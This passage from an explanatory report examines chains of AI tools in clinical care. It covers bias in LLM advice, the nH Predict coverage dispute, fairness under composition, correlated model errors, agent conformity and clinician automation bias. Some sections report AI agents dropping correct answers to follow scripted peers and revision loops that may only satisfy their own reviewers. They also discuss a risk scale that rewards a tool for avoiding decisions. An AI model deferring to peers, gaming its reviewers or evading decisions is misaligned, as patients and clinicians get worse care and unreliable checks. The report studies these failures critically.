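These numbers are invented, and few patients could put figures on such harms. Patients may also misjudge the danger, or change their minds once they understand it. But a clinician doesn't need exact weights. It may be enough to ask the patient whether she would still want to go home if one in twenty patients like her had a serious bleed, and what would have to change for her to stay. If the chance of a serious bleed were 30%, the expected harm of going home would be 30 units, and admission would be better under all three sets of weights.

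### Which side a language model takes

A language model that writes advice in prose has no visible threshold, but its recommendations still favour some interests over others, and a simple change of instructions can change which ones. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Kun-Hsing Yu, Isaac Kohane and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the case of a short child whose doctor was considering growth hormone. GPT-4 supported the treatment when told to act as the child's specialist and argued against it when told to act for the insurer, although the child's measurements were the same both times.

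A recommendation tool instructed to "avoid unnecessary admissions" and one instructed to "avoid missed emergencies" could give Mrs Pardo opposite advice, each with a fluent medical justification. This flexibility is useful if a hospital wants to hear both arguments, but it's a hazard in a chain, because a vendor may write the instruction once and no clinician may ever read it.

Changing a model's instructions doesn't reliably give it the intended values. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models for Categorical Decisions*, Kohane (2024) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced pairs of simulated patients to prioritise, and compared their choices with an expert clinician's. Kohane then tried to increase their agreement with the clinician by changing the prompts. Results varied widely, and some models that had agreed well with the clinician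 agreed less afterwards. Small changes to the target preferences also changed which model performed best. A hospital therefore can't treat one test against one doctor's preferences as a general measure of how well a model's values fit.

A model's advice can reflect priorities that hardly anyone would defend. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, changing how the patient was described, such as by race, income or housing, but not the clinical details. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income. They sent patients described as Black or homeless to urgent care more often, and for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. The fact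 that the advice changed at all matters more than the direction of the change, since more intervention is not always better care.

In the test described earlier, ChatGPT Health often understated emergencies, which in effect trades more missed emergencies for fewer urgent visits. The test can't show whether the system recognised the danger and judged it tolerable or failed to recognise it. A researcher could investigate this by asking for the probability of an emergency separately from the advice and checking which was wrong. A hospital would have to repeat such tests whenever it replaced a model, because a new version may weigh harms differently even if its medical knowledge has improved.

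### A wish with nowhere to go

Suppose the scribe accurately records that Mrs Pardo wants to avoid admission because her husband can't manage alone. The diagnostic model reads this sentence and rightly ignores it, because it has no bearing on whether she is bleeding. The recommendation tool receives only her diagnosis, medicines and the guidelines. The coding tool reads the sentence but doesn't need it. The clinic's social worker could find someone to stay with her husband that evening, but no component sends the social worker anything.

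Unlike the information lost at the handoffs described earlier, her wish was passed on every time and is in the record for anyone to read, so a more complete note would change nothing. The chain has no step at which her wish can change a decision, and no person or tool with the authority to make that change.

One result of such arrangements is what philosophers call *moral distance*. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023), in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, use the term for the separation between a decision and the person it affects, which makes harmful decisions easier to make. They distinguish *proximity distance*, when the decision maker never meets the person, from *bureaucratic distance*, when each participant performs a small part of a long procedure, and argue that AI increases both. As a remedy they propose the ethics of care, a moral theory that starts from people's circumstances,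 vulnerability and dependence on one another. It suits the case of Mrs Pardo, who refuses admission because somebody depends on her.

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin acknowledge that distance also has advantages. A bed manager who heard every patient's story might favour the most articulate patients. Their argument is conceptual, and its examples, such as Amazon's automated dismissal of delivery drivers, come mainly from outside medicine. A chain can also produce this failure without any loss of empathy. The designer of the recommendation tool may care a great deal about patients like Mrs Pardo, but the tool can't take her husband into account if it has no input for him.

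### A forecast of when care will end

All three problems may arise in the disputed case of nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long patients will need rehabilitation. Its owner, the UnitedHealth Group subsidiary naviHealth, uses it for members of Medicare Advantage plans. In these plans, the US government pays private insurers a fixed amount per member to provide its health insurance for older people, so a shorter stay in a nursing facility saves the insurer money.

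UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of the chain:

1. nH Predict compares the patient with similar past patients and estimates the length of stay, the function she will regain and the help she will need at home.
2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to plan her discharge and to help set the dates for reviewing her coverage. The coordinator may approve more days but may not refuse them.
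3. A medical director, who is a doctor, reviews any case that the coordinator can't approve, and applies Medicare's criteria to it.
4. If the medical director refuses further coverage, the patient can appeal.

UnitedHealth Group states that medical directors do not rely on nH Predict when they refuse care. It also says that since May 2023 coordinators have not used the tool for any part of prior authorisation, the approval needed before a stay begins. That wording does not rule out earlier use in prior authorisation.

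Even if this account is correct, the forecast can affect coverage by influencing when reviews happen. Suppose that at each review a medical director wrongly ends coverage for 10% of patients who still qualify. A patient who qualifies throughout her stay then has a 10% risk of wrongly losing coverage if she is reviewed once, and a risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, if she is reviewed four times, although the doctors apply the same standard at every review. The size of this effect is unknown, because UnitedHealth Group says coordinators set the dates by their own clinical judgement, and Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway.

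The forecast is also a proxy for how long a patient needs to stay. Even if it correctly gives the typical stay for similar patients, many of them will need longer. Past stays may partly reflect what insurers were willing to pay for. nH Predict estimates how much help a patient will need from a carer, but Mrs Pardo's difficulty is that she is a carer herself.

**What the Senate inquiry found.** The majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, and two competitors. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) includes these rates at which UnitedHealthcare initially refused prior authorisation:

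| Type of request | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| All care in facilities after a hospital stay | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |

naviHealth's first full year of managing these requests for UnitedHealthcare was 2022. The overall rate barely moved, so anyone monitoring only that figure would have missed the change. But the table covers admissions, and the company says nH Predict is used mainly after admission. The inquiry did not show that the tool caused the refusals, and its report calls the figures troubling whether software or human discretion produced them.

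In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed review. An internal committee recorded in its minutes that reviews became faster and refusals more common, and it attributed the refusals to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. Clinicians who used the model refused more often, and the subcommittee's staff note that the minutes do not describe the model taking decisions away from them. Software can therefore change how many patients humans refuse, even under a rule that only a human may refuse care.

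The report also describes a patient for whom nH Predict forecast 16.6 days of care in 2019. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth ended coverage on day 17. This single match could mean that the forecast drove the decision, or only that it was accurate. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* records UnitedHealthcare's response that the report mischaracterised its programme and clinical practices.

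**What the lawsuit alleges.** Patients and their families sued in November 2023, in a case named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who had broken his leg and ankle. They say that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026), a summary by a prominent critic of insurers, reports the complaint's best-known figures: patients won about 90% of appeals, but only about 0.2% appealed. The 90% figure can't be the tool's "error rate", though many people have repeated it as one. On those numbers, 20 of every 10,000 patients refused coverage would appeal and 18 would win, while the other 9,980 cases would remain unexamined.

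Potter also relays a report by the news organisation STAT that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the days nH Predict forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours, so the target presumably applied to averages over many patients. If the report is right, coordinators were also judged by a proxy, agreement with the model. Ending stays on schedule would then have made the forecasts look accurate, much like the self-fulfilling predictions discussed earlier.

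No court has decided whether any of this is true. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March, the same court's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on what nH Predict was for and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid coordinators, which bears directly on the alleged target, but it may withhold the source code and data. The order leaves for later the central question of whether nH Predict determines coverage.

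A trial is at least a year away. Elkins (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may now be later, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest (*Minute Entry*, 1 September 2026).

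**How well appeals correct the chain.** *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), provides better figures on appeals, though not for nH Predict. It covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. According to UnitedHealth Group, coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for such requests by then. naviHealth refused 14% of the requests it handled, while insurers refused 11% of those they handled themselves and other contractors refused 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

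Across all the insurers in the review, patients or their doctors appealed 18% of refusals. naviHealth refused 140 of every 1,000 requests. If the same share of its refusals were appealed, about 25 led to an appeal, 24 of those succeeded, and some 115 refusals went unchallenged. People probably appeal when their case is strong, and insurers may reverse a refusal because new documents arrive, so 97% is probably too high an estimate of the share of mistakes among the unchallenged refusals. The appeal step corrects a mistake only if someone appeals, and Mrs Pardo might well not appeal, because she speaks little English, has a husband to look after and has a few days to respond.

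Two senators have asked the three insurers for some of the missing numbers. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, reproduces the letter to Humana. The letter requests the number of patients who received a notice that coverage would end, their average stay beforehand, and how many of those who won an appeal then got another notice. UnitedHealthcare received a similar letter. With such records, a regulator could follow a patient through the whole chain instead of looking at each refusal separately.

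### Fair parts, unfair whole

Checking every component for fairness is not enough for a hospital to protect patients like Mrs Pardo. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that components can each satisfy a standard definition of fairness and still violate it when they work together.

One of the definitions they use is *individual fairness*, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Suppose two patients are so alike that their chances of a correct result should differ by no more than 5 percentage points. Each of four steps handles one of them correctly with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.90, so every step passes. If the steps fail independently, the chances of getting through all four are

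0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 and 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.66

The gap has grown to about 16 points, over three times what the definition allows.

*Group fairness* compares averages, such as the shares of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking patients that a step handles correctly. The whole pipeline can be unfair even if the groups do equally well at every step, for example when two steps each pass 80 of 100 patients from each group.

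| Group | Patients lost at step 1 | Patients lost at step 2, tested separately | Get through both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | Numbers 1 to 20 | Numbers 1 to 20 | 80 |
| Spanish-speaking | Numbers 1 to 20 | Numbers 21 to 40 | 60 |

Among the English speakers, both steps fail on the same people, perhaps those with vague symptoms. Among the Spanish speakers, the scribe fails on patients whose interpreter left something out, while the diagnostic model fails on different patients, those with vague symptoms. An auditor who tested each step separately on all 200 patients would find no difference between the groups. The difference in overall failure rates can be larger in longer chains. With four steps that each fail on 5% of both groups, it can reach 15 percentage points.

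Dwork and Ilvento also consider systems that compete for the same person. In an invented medical example, a clinic sends each patient at most one message a week. One tool invites people to bowel screening and another sends reminders to carers, and each treats everyone on its own list fairly. If the carers' reminders take priority, carers such as Mrs Pardo will receive fewer screening invitations than other people with the same risk. Neither tool's developer could detect this from that tool's records alone.

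Treating groups unequally at one step can also make their results more equal at the end. Giving longer appointments to patients who need an interpreter may do this, but a rule that every component must treat all groups identically would forbid it.

Speech recognition is a plausible source of unequal failures at the first step. Togunwa and Platt cite work by Koenecke and colleagues (2020), who tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems got about 35 of every 100 words wrong for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. The recordings were interviews, not consultations, and speech recognition has improved much since then, so the figures don't describe today's scribes. Not every wrong word matters, but a lost "not" or a wrong drug name can. Togunwa and Platt also report that notes produced with earlier speech recognition software had word error rates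 of 7% to 10%, and that some clinically significant errors remained after clinicians reviewed them.

A hospital would again need linked records from the whole chain to learn whether such errors add to those of later components or fall on the same patients, and it may need them for more patients than it expects. Detecting the gap between 80% and 60% with the usual statistical confidence would require about 80 patients per group. Detecting a gap between 90% and 85% would require nearly 700 per group, and a clinic with few Spanish-speaking patients might take years to see that many.

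## Does a second reader, human or model, catch the error?

Suppose a clinic's diagnostic model is wrong about 10 of every 100 patients, and the clinic adds a second reader, either a person or another model, to check its answers. If the second reader misses 20% of the model's errors, 2 of those 10 errors remain. If it misses 60%, because the patients the model gets wrong also tend to be hard for the second reader, 6 remain. The second reader could have the same overall accuracy in both cases.

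The difference lies in the correlation between the two readers' errors, written ρ. It is 0 when their errors are independent, and it rises as their errors fall on the same patients. If both answer a yes-or-no question, and they err on shares p₁ and p₂ of the patients, the share that both get wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.20, this equals 0.02 + 0.12ρ, so a correlation of one-third raises the rate of undetected errors from 2% to 6%.

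A second reader also objects to correct answers. In this example, the model is wrong about 10 patients in 100 and the reader about 20. If their errors are uncorrelated, they disagree about 26 patients, and the model is wrong about 8 of those and right about 18. Someone still has to work out who is right in each case, because a clinic that always accepted the reader's objection would make 20 errors instead of the model's 10.

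### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying the checker from a different company to lower the correlation may not help much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 downloadable models judge the same true and false statements. They took verdicts from the models' text answers and, using simple classifiers, from their internal activity. With one kind of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. In the example above, that difference would reduce undetected errors only from 6.3% to 5.1%.

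In the study, pairs of models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families than within them. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a hospital would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made each model.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester asks each model separately about a statement and its opposite, such as "her haemoglobin has fallen" and "her haemoglobin has not fallen". A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do this, they share an error. The method can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

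Better models do not necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even those made by different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, since good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

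Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. But the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. The pattern also appears where answers are more definite. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but their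 majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%.

An average of pairwise correlations can also fail to show how often every reader is wrong about the same case. Suppose three readers each misjudge two of four patients, and every pair of readers has exactly one mistake in common. If their mistakes concern patients 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, every patient has at least one reader who is right. If they concern patients 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4, all three readers misjudge patient 1. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that their pairwise correlations predicted. Voting, or any other way of choosing among the models' answers, could not have got those problems right.

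The medical evidence is somewhat more encouraging. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the 100 cases on which each model scored worst and reported low overlap between models, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two models therefore typically shared about 39 of their worst 100 cases.

People seem to complement models better than other models do. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), most of the models outperformed the average physician. Yet when a model's list omitted the correct diagnosis, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. This strongly supports using a human second reader, even one less accurate than the model.

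Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) say in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that, to their knowledge, nobody has published a count of the errors that unaided clinicians and a fixed model share on a hospital's own cases. They propose an audit to produce one and illustrate it with an invented example of 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 80 cases, only the model in 60, and both in 15, about twice the 7 expected if their errors were independent. The model is still right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, so a second reader can be worth having even when its errors are correlated with the first reader's.

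The audit needs a great many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if the shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000.

### When agents see one another's answers

The studies so far concern readers who answer separately. In a chain, a reviewer usually sees the answer it is meant to check, and this can lead it to repeat an error it would not have made on its own.

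Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Catching Agents*, tested this in August on committees of clinical models. In their paired design, an agent answered the same medical exam question both alone and after seeing one or two peers commit to a wrong answer that the researchers had scripted. The scripted answer always differed from the one the agent gave alone, so a switch to it suggests that the peers influenced the agent.

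| What the agent saw | How often it adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One peer giving an arbitrary wrong answer | 0 of 20 questions |
| Two peers giving the same wrong answer | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Hard questions, no warning | 64% of 120 |
| Hard questions, with a warning that peers may be wrong | 37% of 120 |
| Hard questions, with an instruction to review critically | 12% of 120 |

In 12 of the 15 adoptions, the agent had been right on its own. The two peers gave only their answers, without any argument. Tone also mattered. In another test, agents adopted a wrong answer in 42% of cases when it was stated confidently and in 14% when it was hedged.

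The zero for a single peer is weak evidence that a two-step chain is safe, because with only 20 questions the true rate could be as high as about 17%. Agents also adopted a single peer's wrong answer on 73% of hard questions when the peer supported it with reasons drawn from the case, as a diagnostic model does when it explains its conclusion to a reviewer.

A false message from an automated "pre-screening" system had a similar effect to the peers. On hard questions from the same exam, it made agents 22 to 26 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it named. A low urgency score from telephone triage could influence the diagnostic model in Mrs Pardo's chain in the same way. On chest X-rays, the false message raised the rate of wrong readings by 30 percentage points in one collection but changed only 1 of 150 readings in another.

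A check for agreement cannot detect this kind of conformity, because the final answer looks the same whether the agent relied on the case or deferred to its peers. The agreement check in the study flagged all 40 committees, including the 25 in which the agent had not switched.

Asking the agent about the same case again in private, without its peers' answers, tests whether they influenced it. If it now answers differently, the peers probably changed its mind. On the exam questions, this method raised a false alarm in 7 of 65 cases where the agent had not adopted a scripted wrong answer. The false alarms came from a control in which the peers gave the correct answer and the agent switched to it. A clinic that reversed every switch would undo such corrections. Private questioning also can't expose a mistake that the agent makes on its own, because its two answers will match.

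These experiments were small, and one set of 35 X-rays came from only ten patients. Every agent was either Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite. An independent rerun of one X-ray experiment gave different results in about half of 417 cases. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues attribute the differences to a change in how the software drew labels on the images. The results on exam questions do not depend on those labels.

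Conformity also occurs in models other than Gemini. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined 14,400 cases across six multi-agent designs and several language models. In 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. In 29%, the final decision gave undue weight to an agent's assigned role, and in 5% an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view. These percentages are rough, because a language model made the judgements and medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 positive findings in a sample they checked.

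### Hints from a simulated human

A human who steps in at the right moment might break a false consensus. Liu, Mehta and colleagues tested this idea in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (September 2026), but no human intervened. The model GPT-4.1 played the patient, the doctor, a specialist, the laboratory and an adviser whose hints stood in for human intervention. The adviser knew the correct diagnosis and gave either a correct or an incorrect hint at a "fault point", a turn at which the doctor agent's leading diagnosis had changed sharply.

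Without a hint, the doctor agent diagnosed 50% of cases correctly. Accuracy rose to 56% with a hint about the right area of medicine, and to 60% when the hint included reasons. With incorrect hints, accuracy was 48%, slightly lower than with no hint. Each test used 50 cases or fewer, so a difference of two percentage points could come from a single case.

The abstract reports gains of up to 40% and losses of up to 6%, but the detailed results do not support either figure well. In one set of 25 cases, incorrect hints during the patient interview reduced accuracy from 60% to 32%, a much larger loss. The largest gains are measured from a baseline the paper lists as 19% for another set of 25 cases, but no whole number of correct answers out of 25 gives 19%.

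The study suggests that the agent follows both good and bad hints. A real clinician would not know the answer in advance, so the benefit of intervening would depend on how often she was right when the agent was wrong. Even correct hints had a drawback, since they sometimes led the agent to settle on a diagnosis early and skip the specialist.

### Peer review among agents

Other systems rely on agents to intervene. In *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues, 2026), one model writes an answer to a medical question and two others review it. One reviewer counts violations of the American Medical Association's nine ethical principles, and the other rates the risk of harm from 1 to 5. If either score is above 2, the first model revises the answer, for up to five rounds.

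On 900 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, the violation score fell by 89% when DeepSeek R1 was the writer and by 85% when Med-PaLM was. These reductions are large, but the reviewers who guided the revisions also produced the final scores. If a writer revises until two reviewers approve, the final answers will meet those reviewers' standards, whether or not the answers are safer. Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians need to validate the reviewers' judgements. An independent panel that scored the first and last drafts without knowing which was which would provide much better evidence.

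The risk scale assigns level 4 to any diagnostic or treatment suggestion that could cause harm if followed, and only levels 1 and 2 pass. Advice to stop Mrs Pardo's anticoagulant could cause harm if she has a clot rather than a bleed, so it might fail, while general information about anticoagulants would pass. That standard may suit a public chatbot, but in a clinical chain it would reward a recommendation tool for avoiding the decision.

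### Can a reviewer check a note from the note alone?

A reviewer who has only the note can look for contradictions and for statements that make no medical sense. Language models are worse at this than their usual scores suggest. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 models on pairs of notes that differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. The models saw each note separately and had to say whether it contained an error.

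Each pair had one correct note and one with an error, and random guessing would classify both correctly in about 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse. They tended to give both notes the same verdict, often after citing the sentence that differed. Standard scores don't show this, because a model that flags every note catches every error. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad notes, such a model would score 0.67 out of 1 on F1, a common measure of accuracy, without telling any pair apart. The models tested were fairly small ones that a hospital could run on its own computers, and larger ones may do better.

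Structured review can help with such errors. In *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two agents examine a note separately, and a third decides only if they disagree. This raised the accuracy of error detection from 69.6% to 77.0% with the best-performing model. However, all the agents ran on the same underlying model, and if the first two make the same mistake, the third never reviews the note.

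Zhang and Beheshti tested only notes with a wrong sentence, not notes with a missing one. A reviewer can detect an omission from a coherent note only with evidence from outside the note, as with the false denial in the interpreter study. Two reviewers who read the same defective note are likely to miss the same error, however different the reviewers are.

### The clinician who signs

Mrs Pardo's clinician has an advantage over the other reviewers because she was in the room. She may remember a symptom that the note omits, and she can ask about it again. But she reads a finished draft at the end of a visit, with other patients waiting, and may accept it without enough checking, a tendency called *automation bias*.

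Training physicians to use AI does not fully protect them from its errors. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when a language model gave them incorrect recommendations, even though they had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI.

Experience partly protects readers from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

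| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps include both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm. The 30% error rate was also unusually high. Rarer errors would do less total damage, but each might be harder to catch because readers would have more reason to trust the system.

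According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, and explanations do not reliably help. A clinician can easily look up a dose to see if it is wrong, but to catch an omission from a scribe's draft, they have to recall the conversation or replay it.

The doctor checking the drafts also has little time. At the error rate in the Davis pilot, a doctor who spent one minute checking each of 20 drafts would use 20 minutes a day to find roughly one potentially serious error. That might be a good use of 20 minutes, but it would take up much of the time the scribe is supposed to save.

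Controlled evidence on time is limited. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it averaged 565, a difference that could be due to chance. These times cover the whole case, so they do not isolate the time spent checking the model's output.

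The same trial also shows the opposite failure, in which clinicians make too little use of good advice. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that AI assistance did not improve the performance of 227 radiologists on average, because they gave the model's output too little weight. Clinicians need to know when the model is likely to be wrong, and a fluent draft seldom reveals this, so a hospital can't solve the problem by telling them to be more sceptical.

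Some results are better. In a randomised trial cited by *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. But the paper's own randomised simulation, in which a model made suggestions during the consultation, found signs of overreliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's reports from those of doctors who had not. This counts against wholesale copying, but does not show that the doctors would have caught a serious error. Doctors may also respond differently to alerts during routine care, which researchers have studied in Kenya.

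The order in which the clinician and model answer may matter as much as who they are. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from the randomised trial first described in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). The model's list contained all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first. A model that sees the clinician's diagnoses before answering may therefore appear to confirm a diagnosis it would not have reached independently.

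Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's, and that an independent second clinician settle any disagreement. This works better for a diagnosis than for a note, because a clinician who first wrote her own note would not need the scribe. She could instead write down the two or three most important facts before opening the draft. For Mrs Pardo, these would be the black stools, the anticoagulant and the husband at home. This would take a few seconds and give her something to check the draft against before signing. Her signature, whatever its legal effect, does not show that she made such a check.

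## Have deployed chains improved patients' outcomes?

Somebody usually has to act on a tool's output before it can help a patient. If a tool flags that Mrs Pardo's note doesn't mention her stools, her clinician still has to ask about them, order a test, and find her a bed if she is bleeding. Researchers have followed such sequences in three areas of real care: primary care in Kenya, lung cancer diagnosis in England, and breast screening in Sweden and Germany. In each, they measured the step that the AI changed and a later patient outcome.

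### Primary care in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, relies on clinical officers, who train for three years instead of taking a medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the visit record each time the officer finishes a field, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, and then shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer still makes every decision.

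*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinical officers who had the AI tool with visits to those who did not, 39,849 in all. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to about one fewer for every 14 visits.

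Penda took several attempts to get the advice to officers at the right moment. Officers had to open an earlier version themselves, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back.

The study has some weaknesses. Most of its team came from Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. The physicians judged care from the written record, so an officer who wrote fuller notes could appear to make fewer errors without treating patients any differently. (In the psychiatric study of scribes, fuller notes were associated with fewer interventions.) When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be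 due to chance.

A randomised trial followed in 2026. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. The research assistants who phoned the patients did not know which officers had the tool.

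In a sample of 2,000 visits, the records were again better when officers had the tool, with about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool but is also consistent with no effect.

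**How the adjustment can reverse the result.** Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why the raw rates lean one way and the adjusted odds the other, but the spread of patients across clinics suggests a reason. The trial randomised officers, and the two groups of officers saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where the AI group saw most of its patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Two invented clinics show the effect:

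| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with many failures | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with few failures | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 87 of 4,000 (2.2%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse in the total, a pattern called *Simpson's paradox*. Comparing officers within the same clinic removes this distortion, so the adjusted figure is more trustworthy, though still uncertain. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 independent confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all clinics.

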